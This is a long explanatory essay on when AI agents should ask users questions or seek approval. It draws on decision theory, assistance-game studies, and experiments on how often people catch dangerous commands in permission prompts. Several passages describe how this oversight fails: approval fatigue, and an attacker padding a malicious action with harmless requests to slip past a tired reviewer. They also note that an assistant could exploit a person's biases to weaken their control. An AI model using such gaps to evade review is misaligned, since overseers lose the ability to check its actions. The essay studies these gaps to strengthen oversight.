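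Searching further ahead helped in only one of the games. With simulated players, it raised the savings in the door game from 54% to 62%, but increased the time per move from 0.03 to 2.6 seconds. In the cooking game, it made almost no difference.

In a third test, the assistant suggested three folders whenever a simulated user opened or saved a file. If the user ignored them and clicked elsewhere, the assistant used that as evidence to make new suggestions. The user needed 1.23 clicks on average, compared with 1.37 with an earlier program that made suggestions only once and considered fewer folders.

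Suggestions like these can replace questions when a wrong one does no harm. Fern and colleagues prove this for an assistant that always makes the suggestion that suits the largest share of the goals still possible. Each time the person rejects a suggestion, the assistant can rule out at least half of the remaining probability. With 226 possible folders, all equally likely at first, the person will reject at most seven suggestions. The proof assumes that the person accepts every useful suggestion and can ignore the rest, so it doesn't cover deleting a branch, which the user can't ignore once it has happened.

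*A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* (Fern and Tadepalli, 2010) describes asking the user as one option, alongside helping with the most likely goal or doing something useful for many goals. It notes that asking was often difficult because people and computers did not share a language. Language models have largely removed that obstacle, so asking is now a stronger alternative to relying on watching the user.

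Laidlaw and colleagues applied the assistance POMDP to a much larger problem. Their assistant helps a player build a house in Minecraft, a game of placing and breaking blocks, without being shown the design. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, too many to list, so a neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the player will do next. A search program then uses these predictions to try out possible moves.

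An assistant that learned by ordinary trial and error did almost nothing, because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong. An assistant trained with the new method built about 26% of the house and reduced a simulated player's actions from 245 to 179. Human players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for an assistant that had learned by imitating a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. In a separate test, the assistant did just as well when the researchers switched off the search after training, so developers can do the planning that needs the most computation in advance.

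The Minecraft assistant cannot ask questions either. It starts with jobs that require little knowledge of the design, such as digging the foundation, and learns from corrections. When it built the walls too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest. Laidlaw and colleagues propose training language models in a similar way, where the model's actions are messages and its goal is to complete a hidden task. The model would then have a reason to ask a clarifying question whenever the answer would help it complete the task.

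The method also needs a realistic model of the person. Simulated players that only maximized their reward built much faster than real people and predicted their actions poorly. A planner that relied on such a model might expect a user to notice a mistake or answer a question much sooner than a real user would. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues) presents the first provably efficient learning algorithms for an assistant that repeatedly works with the same person and sees only that person's actions.

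### How quickly an answer loses its value

To decide when to ask, an agent also needs to know how much it would lose by waiting. Gulati and colleagues start from a simple bound:

VOI(*t*) ≤ VOI(0) × (1 − *C*(*t*))

VOI(*t*) is the value of getting the missing fact at point *t* in the run, and *C*(*t*) is the share of the agent's actions so far that depend on that fact. If 60% of the actions depend on it, the answer has at most 40% of its original value. This bound assumes that the agent cannot undo those actions. The answer may be worth less than the bound because the agent may have trouble fitting it into work it has already done.

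For an approval question, *C* stays close to zero until the agent acts. The coding agent can therefore wait to ask "May I delete these branches?" until just before it runs the command, if the user will still be available. It should ask earlier whether the user meant local or remote branches, because otherwise it may waste time checking the wrong ones.

Gulati and colleagues expected that supplying a missing goal would help most at the start, because the goal affects everything that follows. They expected the value of supplying a missing input, such as which file to use, to fall more gradually. To test this, they took 84 tasks from LHAW, a collection of deliberately incomplete tasks, and measured how many actions each model needed with complete instructions. In later runs, they supplied the missing fact after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of that number of actions, in a message such as "By the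 way, please give me the result in CSV format." They also ran each task with the fact supplied from the start and with it never supplied. With three attempts each and up to four models, they made 6,048 runs.

The table shows how often at least one of the three attempts succeeded. The tool tasks are short, taking 6 to 20 actions, and the code repairs fix problems in real software. Each case is one model working on one version of a task.

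| When the model got the missing fact | Goal, tool tasks | Input, tool tasks | Constraint, tool tasks | Goal, code repairs | Input, code repairs | Constraint, code repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the start | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.12 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| At 10% | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| At 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| At 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
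| At 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| At 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Number of cases | 18 | 28 | 23 | 21 | 24 | 31 |

On the tool tasks, most of the benefit of supplying a missing goal disappears between 10% and 30% of the run, and by 70% supplying it makes no difference. In one task, the user wants a CSV file but asks only for data in a format suitable for a spreadsheet. If the models learn this at 10%, they produce the right file. By 50%, two of the three models have built their work around another format and have to throw away three to five actions. By 90%, all three have finished in the wrong format.

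A missing input does less damage because the agent can sometimes find it without asking. When a task mentions "the customer database" without naming a table, the models list the tables and eventually find the right one, though asking would save them the search.

The tool tasks don't show when an agent should ask about a constraint, because the models did no better when they knew it from the start. On the code repairs, knowing the constraint from the start raised the success rate from 0.56 to 0.81, and learning it 90% of the way through the task still raised the rate to 0.68.

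Gulati and colleagues' results do not support the claim in their abstract that any clarification after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than never asking. On the code repairs, supplying a missing goal, input or constraint worked better than never supplying it at every point, including 90% of the way through. The clearest sign of harm in the table is on the tool tasks, where success was 0.25 when a missing input was supplied at 90% and 0.33 when it was never supplied, a difference of about two cases out of 28.

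The samples are all small. For goals on the tool tasks, the fall from 0.78 to 0.39 is a fall from 14 successes to 7. The code repairs may also understate the effect of timing, because a model with complete instructions finished some of them in one action. On those repairs, all five messages arrived at the same point. On a third set of tasks, which imitate office work, success was at most 29% even with full instructions, and supplying a missing goal earlier or later had no reliable effect. Gulati and colleagues tested for a last useful moment and found one, at 30% of the run, only for goals and constraints that were essential to the task.

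Late answers also waste work. On the office tasks, the share of actions that were absent from runs with full instructions was 0% before the 10% point and 22% before the 90% point. On the code repairs, the number of such actions rose from 0.7 to 10.4. Gulati and colleagues treat these figures as an upper limit on waste, since an action such as looking through a database may be useful even if a fully informed agent would have skipped it.

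Waiting gives an agent time to find some answers itself. This experiment could not show that advantage, because every message contained a fact that the researchers had removed and the model could not have looked up. A real agent that asked for everything at the start would often interrupt its human partner for something it could have found. It makes sense for the agent to look around first, as long as it changes nothing, and then ask before the first action that depends on the answer. If the question is about the goal, that will usually be within the first few actions.

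### When models choose the moment themselves

Gulati and colleagues let three models decide for themselves whether to ask questions in 300 unscripted sessions. Gemini 3 Flash never asked anything, even though all three models' instructions stated that the task might be missing critical information and that they should use the question tool to get it.

The models that asked questions usually waited until well into the task. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 50%. By then, in the tool tasks, clarifying a missing goal had lost most of its value, though clarifying a missing input was still slightly useful.

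However, the unscripted sessions used the office tasks, where supplying a missing goal earlier or later had made no reliable difference. The conclusion that models ask about goals too late therefore depends on results from other kinds of task. Newer models have also replaced all four that Gulati and colleagues tested.

Asking more questions was not associated with better results. GPT-5.2 averaged 1.7 questions in the sessions where it asked any, and completed 3% of all its sessions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never asked more than one question in a session and completed 11%. GPT-5.2 also asked more specific questions, such as whether a quarter was fiscal or calendar. The gap in completion rates may reflect how well each model handles office software, so it is weak evidence about the effect of asking questions.

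### Choosing a moment that suits the person

The best time for the agent to ask may be a bad time for the user, who is often in the middle of something else. Adamczyk and Bailey (2004), in *If Not Now, When?*, tested whether they could predict good and bad moments to interrupt someone. They first showed 25 people recordings of computer tasks and asked them to mark where one step ended and another began. They predicted that the best time to interrupt would be between two steps that most viewers recognized, and the worst would be partway through a step.

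Sixteen students then edited documents, summarized videos and searched for publications online. During most tasks, a news item filled the screen, and they had to choose a headline for it before continuing. In the editing task, for example, the item appeared either just after the student finished a correction or while they were typing one.

The students reported 56% less annoyance when interrupted at the predicted best moments than at the worst, and 43% less than at random ones. They also reported less frustration, time pressure and mental effort, but did not rate their own performance significantly differently. An experimenter watched each student's screen and triggered the interruptions by hand, but an agent would have to do both itself. The news items also had nothing to do with the students' work, unlike most questions from an agent.

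*Assistance or Disruption?* (2025) tests automatic rules for timing offers of help. An AI assistant offered programmers help 398 times, after events such as a change to the code or a pause in typing. The programmers engaged with 53% of the offers and ignored or missed 35%, and 12% disrupted their work. They engaged most often after changing several lines (73%), writing a comment (69%) or running the program (67%). A pause was a less reliable signal, because a programmer who has stopped typing may be thinking. The programmers preferred to try solving a problem themselves before asking for help.

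*Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026), a five-day field study, also recommends waiting for a clear boundary, such as a failed build or test run. For offers made mid-task, it recommends making them less prominent or letting users choose how they appear. Both programming studies are about offers of help, which a user can ignore without delaying the work, whereas an agent that has asked a question may be unable to continue until the user replies.

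The agent therefore has to weigh the user's convenience against its own progress. Suppose a question's disruption to the user rates 3 now, while they are typing, but 1 five minutes from now, when their tests finish. The agent should wait unless the delay would do more than 2 units of harm on the same scale. If it has other work that doesn't depend on the answer, it loses almost nothing by waiting. If it would spend those five minutes on a goal it may have misunderstood, it may do better to interrupt. If the user is about to leave for the night, the agent should ask now about anything it is likely to need before morning.

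## Judging how far the human's answer can be relied on

In the original branch calculation, the user always answered correctly, and the question was worth 5. A real user may approve the deletion without reading the list. Suppose the user approves every appropriate deletion but catches only 13.6% of the inappropriate ones, which is how often paid testers caught a dangerous command in an experiment by Anthropic. An agent that asks and follows the answer gains 10 in the 95% of cases where the deletion is appropriate. In most of the other 5%, it gets a mistaken yes and loses 100. It averages 5.18, compared with 4.5 for deleting without asking, so the question is worth 0.68, which is less than the 1 that asking subtracts. Asking breaks even when the user catches 20% of the inappropriate deletions.

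Users can also refuse actions that they would have welcomed on a closer look. Let *p* be the chance that the action is appropriate, *G* the gain if it is, and *L* the loss if it isn't. The user catches a share *k* of inappropriate actions and wrongly refuses a share *w* of appropriate ones. If the agent would otherwise have acted, the value of asking, before its cost, is:

(1 − *p*) × *k* × *L* − *p* × *w* × *G*

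The value of asking is the damage that the user prevents minus the benefit that the user turns away. If the user catches 13.6% of bad deletions, wrongly refusing about 7% of good ones cancels the whole benefit of asking, and refusing more than that makes the value negative. I. J. Good's theorem that free information never hurts doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that the agent may ignore an unhelpful answer, and an agent that has asked for permission can't ignore a no.

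If the agent would otherwise have dropped the action, the value is:

*p* × (1 − *w*) × *G* − (1 − *p*) × (1 − *k*) × *L*

This second formula applies if a wrong deletion would lose 1,000. Asking a perfect answerer was worth 9.5 in that case, the most of any case in the original table. If the user catches only 13.6% of bad deletions, an agent that acts on every yes averages −33.7, compared with 0 for leaving the branches alone. The user would have to catch at least 83% to make asking worthwhile. An agent should therefore give a careless yes less weight when the action is more dangerous. Such a yes is weak evidence anyway, since it raises the agent's belief that the deletion is appropriate only from 95% to 95.7%.

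### What people catch

Anthropic published the experiment in August 2026. A research vendor recruited 1,053 professional testers, who worked on coding tasks with Claude Code and answered its permission prompts. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the dangerous command, which did not run either way.

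The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands. The classifier in auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands. It blocked 800 that the testers approved and allowed only six that they refused. Requiring approval from both would therefore have stopped 943, hardly more than the classifier alone.

The 13.6% figure warrants caution. Anthropic tested its own product and published the result in the announcement that made the product the default. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects, so a bad command threatened nothing they cared about. People may read more carefully when their own files are at risk.

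In Claude Code, users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans. The 97% is weak evidence of carelessness, because attentive users would also approve 97% of commands if that many were harmless. The 39% shows that users will push back, and plans may be easier to judge than commands. But users can also reject a plan just to get a better design, so the two rates don't measure the same thing.

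Independent studies have found higher catch rates. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the task required, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the excessive ones. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 20 of the 80 volunteers saw an ordinary approval prompt, and they caught 45% of the bad requests.

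The table puts these rates into the branch example, with a loss of 100.

| Who answers | Bad actions caught | Good actions refused | Value of the question, before cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A perfect answerer | 100% | 0% | 5 |
| People supervising a simulated day | 59.6% | 5.9% | 2.42 |
| Volunteers with an ordinary prompt | 45% | 8.3% | 1.46 |
| Paid coding testers | 13.6% | 0% (assumed) | 0.68 |

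The higher rates probably overstate how often an ordinary user would catch a bad request. Half of the requests in the study by Hossain and colleagues were bad, as were seven of the 18 in Yan's, while each of Anthropic's testers saw only one. People who keep finding problems have more reason to keep looking for them. The studies also differ in what they count as a bad request. In Yan's study, 30 of the 34 people allowed the assistant to phone the airport and confirm a flight. This counted as a miss because the task hadn't called for it, but some of them may have welcomed the call.

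### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline in scrutiny as requests pile up is called approval fatigue. The classifier's catch rate stayed flat over the session. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people, who may have differed in other ways. At these rates, the question in the branch example is worth 0.85 early in the session and 0.25 later.

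Developers report the same thing about themselves. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115 more, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. About a third said they had become less careful over time, a third said they skimmed requests, and a fifth said they approved by default. But 77% said they checked more carefully when the agent asked to write, delete or gain extra privileges. If that is accurate, users are more likely to catch a bad deletion than a bad action in the average request.

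Scrutiny may also decline over months. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people as they reviewed code changes that AI agents had submitted to public projects. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. Comments per review fell by 22% between people's earliest and latest reviews. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, but they did not measure code quality. If the agents' code improved, reviewers would have had less to object to or comment on.

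One-step lookahead leaves out how fatigue from one question reduces the value of later ones. Suppose the agent expects to ask ten more questions like the one about the branches. If a trivial question now lowers the user's catch rate by one percentage point, it reduces the value of each later question by 0.05, for a total loss of 0.5.

Reviewer fatigue can, in principle, make an agent less safe when it asks more often. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes on the first 25 requests, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further request, down to a floor of 20%. When a guard program sent all 125 test actions to this reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent only the riskiest 64% of actions, 42% of the dangerous ones got through, including some that the guard itself let pass. These results follow from the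 fatigue curve, which Turan chose rather than measured.

The simulation also covers an attacker who hides one malicious action among harmless requests. With 50 harmless actions as cover, the attack succeeded 40% of the time against a guard that sent most routine actions to the reviewer. When the guard sent only about a quarter of them, the attack didn't succeed until the attacker used roughly 100 harmless actions.

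### When the human wrongly says no

People who supervise agents sometimes avoid harm mainly by stopping the task. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a study of manipulative web pages, people overseeing an agent were less likely to fall for the tricks in 14 of 16 tasks, largely because they ended the task when the agent did something unexpected. In terms of the formula, they raised both *k* and *w*.

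A refusal is also hard to interpret. If the user refuses to let the agent delete 40 branches, they may want to keep the branches, or the number may have alarmed them. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems let users indicate whether they are refusing one action or ruling out a whole approach.

*Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (De Peuter and Kaski, 2023) presents an assistant that tries to work out why people reject its advice. The assistant suggests actions, and the person decides whether to take them. It is not given the person's goals or biases at the start, so it keeps a belief about both and updates that belief after every response.

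The assistant assumes that the person first picks the best action they can think of, then considers switching to the suggestion. The chance that they switch follows the formula Myers and colleagues used for choices between two actions, except that it depends on what the person believes each action is worth. Because those beliefs can be wrong, the person may reject a suggestion that doesn't suit their goal, or misjudge and reject one that does. The assistant can't tell which happened from a single rejection, but it can from a pattern of responses. For example, someone who turns down every distant museum but accepts similar ones nearby probably likes museums.

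The assistant plans by repeatedly sampling a possible person from its beliefs about who it is advising and simulating how that person would respond to a series of suggestions. It prefers suggestions that lead to good results, and gives some credit to those where the response would reveal what kind of person it is advising.

De Peuter and Kaski tested this on simulated people. In the first task, people chose sights for a day trip from 100 possibilities, and about half refused to consider any sight more than 500 metres from their current route. From the 18th interaction onward, people with the assistant had better trips than those helped by any rival method, most of which learned the person's goals and then took over. After 11 interactions, the assistant also did better than versions that assumed everyone had the bias or that nobody did. In the second task, managing stock for three products,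 some people were too optimistic about demand and others too pessimistic. They scored 185.5 with the assistant's advice and 123.7 alone. A program that knew their goals from the start and made every decision scored 187.6.

Real people are likely to be harder to read than the simulated ones, who followed the same decision model that the assistant used to interpret them. De Peuter and Kaski didn't test what happens when that model is wrong. They also cite a proof that an observer can't always separate a person's biases from their goals. An assistant that expects bias may dismiss a sound refusal as a mistake, and De Peuter and Kaski warn that it could use its knowledge of biases to weaken the person's control.

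When asking for approval, an agent can safely use this method to choose its next proposal, but not to overrule the user's last answer. After the user refuses to delete 40 branches, the agent could propose deleting only the five whose changes are already in the main code. Suppose it is equally likely that the user was alarmed by the number or wants to keep the branches. Suppose also that a user alarmed by the number would accept the smaller proposal 90% of the time, and one who wants to keep the branches would accept it 10% of the time. If the user accepts, the probability that the number caused the refusal rises from 50% to 90%, but the agent still has no permission to delete the other 35 branches.

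### When people switch the assistant off

A user who is interrupted too often may stop the interruptions. In *A Cognitive Framework for Strategic AI Communication*, Mayer and Steyvers (2025) gave 198 people a visual judgement task. Some had a deliberately annoying assistant that popped up uninvited and made them wait six seconds before they could respond. The more often it had appeared recently, the more likely they were to switch it off. They were more likely to switch it back on when the task was hard. *Please Don't Turn Me Off* (Mayer, 2026) reports a later experiment in which people were slow to switch the assistant back on even when its advice would clearly have helped them.

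*When not to help* (Steyvers and Mayer, 2025) treats this as a planning problem. Its model is a POMDP whose hidden state is the person's engagement, meaning the chance that they follow the assistant's advice. Each piece of unnecessary advice cuts engagement by 30%, so three in a row take it from 100% to 34%. Advice that prevents a mistake raises it again. The designer doesn't have to choose a number for annoyance, as they would with a fixed penalty for asking, because the model accounts for annoyance through its later effect, which is that a disengaged person is more likely to ignore advice they need.

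In Steyvers and Mayer's simulations, the best policy was for the assistant to stay silent on familiar tasks and give advice on unfamiliar ones. In one simulated run, people made 91% of decisions correctly under this policy, compared with 85% when the assistant always gave advice and 77% when it never did. In a wider set of simulations with the same settings, the policy beat constant advice by only three percentage points. Steyvers and Mayer had not yet tested the model's assumptions on people, and they modelled an assistant that gives advice rather than one that asks questions.

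Switching off a coding agent's questions can be more dangerous than switching off an adviser, because the agent keeps acting. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 incident reports, found that automatic approval by the user contributed to 80 of them. However, people who turn off the questions may still watch the agent. Usage data described in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) show that experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically more often, but also interrupt the agent more often.

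Some of the annoyance that approval requests cause is easy to avoid. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) examines posts by users of the agent OpenClaw. They objected when the agent asked about a step they had already approved, or asked somewhere they couldn't answer, but not to approval requests in general. One user's approval dialogs never appeared on the screen.

### Getting better answers

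Asking fewer questions to reduce fatigue doesn't guarantee that people read the ones that remain. In Yan's study, a second group of 35 people set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. This reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the group blocked about 20 percentage points less of the overreach than the people who had to approve everything.

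Most of the failures came from prompts that people answered. The people who set rules had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant asked about an excessive action, they approved it 67% of the time. People who reviewed every action individually approved excessive ones 40% of the time. In 24 of the 56 cases where Yan could compare the two answers, people approved an action they had earlier said they would never allow. We can't tell from the study why the two groups' approval rates differed, partly because the people who set rules saw prompts only for categories they had marked "ask". A day of 18 actions may also be too short for fatigue to matter much. Still, both groups felt equally in control, so a user's sense of control is a poor guide to how many excessive actions they catch.

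Reviewing a plan replaces many small questions with one larger one. The 39% rejection rate suggests that people take plans seriously. In a study that Salerno and colleagues describe, 48 participants preferred confirming at points during a task to confirming only at the end, which was the dominant practice according to *When Should Users Check?* (2025). But a user may approve a plan to "delete old branches on the server" before the agent has found out which branches those are, so a person or program still has to check each deletion against what the user had in mind.

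Prompts can also explain more about what an action would do. A prompt to run `setup.py` looks routine, but approving it may authorize anything the script contains. Hossain and colleagues studied a subtler case. A user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor, and the agent later asks to send the auditor `report.csv`. Neither the recipient nor the file name looks wrong, but the agent built the file from the raw invoices several steps earlier. The researchers' new prompt quotes the user's original restriction, shows the exact action, and explains that the auditor would receive raw invoice rows.

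People with this prompt approved 24% of the bad requests, compared with 55% for people with an ordinary prompt. A third group, who had the same facts in a plain log, approved 32.5%, so most of the improvement came from having the information. The difference between this prompt and the log could be chance. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, this prompt was no better than the log.

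The fuller prompt had drawbacks too. People approved 86% of the legitimate requests, down from 92%, and took a median of 33 seconds per decision instead of 16. In the branch example, the fuller prompt raises the value of the question from 1.46 to 2.45. But if the penalty for asking doubles with the reading time, the net gain is about 0.45 with either prompt. If a wrong deletion would lose 150 instead of 100, the fuller prompt has the larger net gain, 2.3 against 1.6. An agent could therefore reserve the long explanation for actions that would do serious harm.

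*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) lists other measures, which don't depend on the reviewer's alertness at the time: breaks, rotation between tasks, later audits and planted test cases, called canaries. An agent can't tell from approvals alone how often a user catches bad requests, because a mistaken approval looks the same as a sound one. A planted bad request that cannot run, like the ones in Anthropic's experiment, would show how carefully the user is reading, but it would also use up some of their attention.

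Automated review avoids fatigue as long as the program makes the decision. In a third group in Yan's study, a model approved eight of the 18 actions by itself and referred the other ten to the person. Those ten included all seven excessive actions, but people approved 46% of the seven. The final result was no better than when people judged every action.

### Whether a classifier can stand in for consent

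Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes a mode in which Claude "makes permission decisions on your behalf". The best argument for this mode is that the realistic alternative is a tired user clicking "approve", which isn't informed consent either. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, a model graded the sessions, and the two groups may have been doing different work because users chose their own mode.

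The argument against this is that judging consent is harder than recognizing danger, as auto mode's misses showed. Anthropic's testers and classifier faced commands that were clearly dangerous from the text alone, but whether a user minds losing a particular branch may depend on a conversation with a colleague that no program has seen. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) analyses systems that decide whether a person or a model should judge each case. Such a system has to identify where each does better, and the paper shows that this is impossible when the person relies on information the system can't observe.

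Yang and colleagues measured the error rates of Claude Code's checker in permission tests. With the error rates for requests that left the limits unstated, and counting each block as a lost gain, using the checker in the branch example would be worth −2.3, so the agent would do better with no check at all. With the rates for requests that stated the limits, it would be worth 4.4, close to the value of a perfect answerer.

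So a classifier can apply only the consent that the user has already expressed, though it probably does this better than the user can at the fiftieth prompt. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to the live systems that customers use.

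## Using past answers to decide when to stop asking

If a user keeps giving the same answer, an agent should eventually be able to stop asking. Suppose the coding agent starts with no idea how often its user would refuse a branch deletion, and treats every refusal rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After *n* approvals and no refusals, the chance of a refusal next time is:

1 / (*n* + 2)

The estimated chance that the user will object is 50% at the start, about 8% after 10 approvals in a row and 1% after 98. In the branch example, a wrong deletion loses 100 and asking subtracts 1. From the ninth approval on, deleting without asking is at least as good as dropping the idea, so asking a reliable user gains an average of 100 / (*n* + 2) before subtracting the 1, where *n* is the number of approvals so far. Asking is therefore better than deleting without asking until the user has given 98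 approvals in a row, when the two are equal.

The number of approvals the agent needs before it stops asking depends mostly on the stakes. It needs eight if a wrong deletion loses 10, and 998 if a wrong deletion loses 1,000. One refusal raises the requirement from 98 approvals to 197. An agent that starts out 95% sure of a yes, as it would be after 18 approvals, needs only 80 more.

The calculation assumes that every approval is correct. If the user catches only 13.6% of inappropriate deletions, as Anthropic's testers did, the next deletion still has about a 7% chance of being inappropriate after 98 approvals.

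One-step lookahead also leaves out the value of what the agent learns from an answer for later cases. After 98 approvals, there is a 1% chance that the next answer is no. A no would double the estimated refusal rate to about 2%, and each later question would then have a net value of about 1. If the agent expects 100 more deletions, this possibility adds about 1 to the value of the next question, doubling that value. An agent that will do the same job for years should therefore keep asking for longer than it would under one-step lookahead.

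The riskiest assumption is that the cases are alike. Suppose all 98 approvals were for the user's own branches, and the next branch belongs to a colleague. If the agent treats this branch like the others, it estimates a 1% chance of refusal and deletes it. If it treats colleagues' branches as a new kind of case, it has no relevant answers and estimates a 50% chance. Deleting would then lose 45 on average, so it asks. One wrong deletion loses as much as skipping 100 questions saves. Auto mode's classifier made a similar mistake when it treated one approval as covering a new action.

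Approval of separate actions doesn't imply approval of combining them. In the case that Hossain and colleagues studied, the user could have approved reading invoices 98 times and emailing the auditor 98 times, and still object to emailing the invoices to the auditor.

Sorting cases into narrower groups is safer but requires more questions. If the agent counts approvals separately for ten kinds of deletion, it needs 980 approvals in total. It can ask fewer questions only if it can tell which past answers are relevant to the present case.

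### How well past permissions predict new ones

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, tested how well a program could predict which permissions a person would grant. They had 205 people imagine training a personal assistant and say which personal data it could share with which tools. A language model then predicted some of each person's answers from a description of the person, their other answers, and the answers of people with similar histories.

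With no earlier answers from the person, the program's predictions were right 66.9% of the time, slightly less often than if it had always predicted yes, since people granted 69% of the requests. Answers about one to four tasks raised the accuracy to 77.7%, and a full history of 4 to 16 tasks raised it to 85.1%. Even with the full history, the person would have refused about 7% of the permissions the program would have granted. In the branch example, the agent should keep asking until that figure falls to 1%. When the program made only its most confident predictions, it was right 94.4% of the time, but it left about three-quarters of the requests to the person.

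A request's topic was a poor predictor of people's answers in the areas where mistakes matter most. About 85% of people either allowed everything or refused everything when the task was about entertainment or smart-home devices, but only 32–44% did for shopping, finance and travel. Some people would share their savings goals but not their bank account details, so approval of one financial request was weak evidence that they would approve the next. The test included only requests that people had marked "always" or "never", so real decisions are probably harder to predict.

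### Competence-aware systems

*Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that learns how much human involvement each action needs. It can carry out an action at any of four levels of autonomy.

| Level | What the person does | What the robot expects to happen |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no autonomy | Carries out the action | Whatever the person usually does |
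| 1: verified | Approves or refuses beforehand | The action's usual result after a yes, no change after a no |
| 2: supervised | Watches and can take over | The action's usual result, unless the person takes over |
| 3: unsupervised | Nothing | The action's usual result |

The robot plans with three models. The first describes its surroundings and what its actions do there. The second lists the levels it may use for each action in each situation. The third predicts how likely the person is to approve, refuse or take over, how much effort their involvement takes, and what they would do after taking over. The robot doesn't know the person's habits at the start, so it estimates them from the feedback it receives.

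At each step, the robot chooses an action and a level together, aiming to reach its goal with the lowest total penalty, which includes the person's effort. Suppose that at a door, the penalty is 3 for having a person open it, 1 for asking permission to open it, and 2 for going another way. If the chance of a yes is estimated at 50%, and a person must open the door after a no, the average penalty for asking is 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5, so the robot goes another way. If the estimate is 80%, the average is only 1.6, so it asks. A robot that chose its route before its level could reach the door without having considered how much help it would need there.

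If the robot finds that an autonomy level it isn't allowed to use would be more efficient, it must get a person's permission before trying that level. Under this rule, which Basich and colleagues call gated exploration, the robot can't decide on its own to stop asking for approval. They also recommend starting with a stricter list of permitted levels where failure would have serious consequences.

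The robot's competence for an action is the most efficient level it could use if it knew exactly how the person would respond. Competence in this sense depends on both the robot and the person, so a robot that can open every door still has low competence if its supervisor won't let it try. Basich and colleagues prove that the robot will eventually operate at its competence in every situation if the person permits every level along the way, the robot keeps encountering all of those situations, and its estimates of the person's responses converge. The proof sets no limit on how long this takes.

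They tested the method on a simulated robot that had to cross roads and open doors to deliver packages around a campus. The doors came in three colours, and what each colour meant differed between buildings, so the robot had to learn from feedback which doors it could open alone. The table shows the percentage of actions it took at each level when it repeated the same delivery.

| Level | First episode | Episode 25 | Episode 100 | Episode 150 |
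|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: person acts | 12.5 | 25.0 | 18.2 | 12.5 |
| 1: robot asks first | 45.8 | 12.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2: person watches | 0 | 50.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3: robot acts alone | 41.7 | 12.5 | 81.8 | 87.5 |

The robot sought approval for 45.8% of its actions in the first episode and for none by episode 100, though it still needed a person to carry out 18.2% of the actions. It had learned that on this route, handing over a difficult action was better than asking about it. The demand on the person rose before it fell. A person performed, approved or watched 58% of the actions in the first episode and 87.5% in episode 25.

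The robot needed an average of about 275 feedback signals over ten trials to reach the best level in almost every situation still on its route. It needed about 375 when the start and destination changed each time. The signals all came from help the robot was already getting, so the person did no extra work to train it.

In another simulation, a self-driving car had to enter the oncoming lane to pass an obstacle. It could ask for permission before pulling out. Once it was in the oncoming lane, stopping to wait for a reply would have been dangerous, so a person had to either watch or drive. Basich and colleagues also limited what the car could infer from each answer, so permission to edge out when an oncoming car was at one distance did not change its estimates for other distances. Even so, the car reached the best level in almost 90% of situations with fewer than 60 signals.

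### When the agent can't see the reason for a refusal

The proof assumes that the person answers consistently and that their pattern of answers doesn't change. But real supervisors form their opinion of a robot while they work with it. Basich and colleagues expect the answers to settle as long as the robot's abilities don't change, and suggest a training period for the person. A coding agent's abilities, however, change whenever the company behind it releases a new model. Approval fatigue is also a problem, because a supervisor who has stopped reading the requests refuses as rarely as one who has come to trust the robot. In both cases, the robot learns that it needs less supervision.

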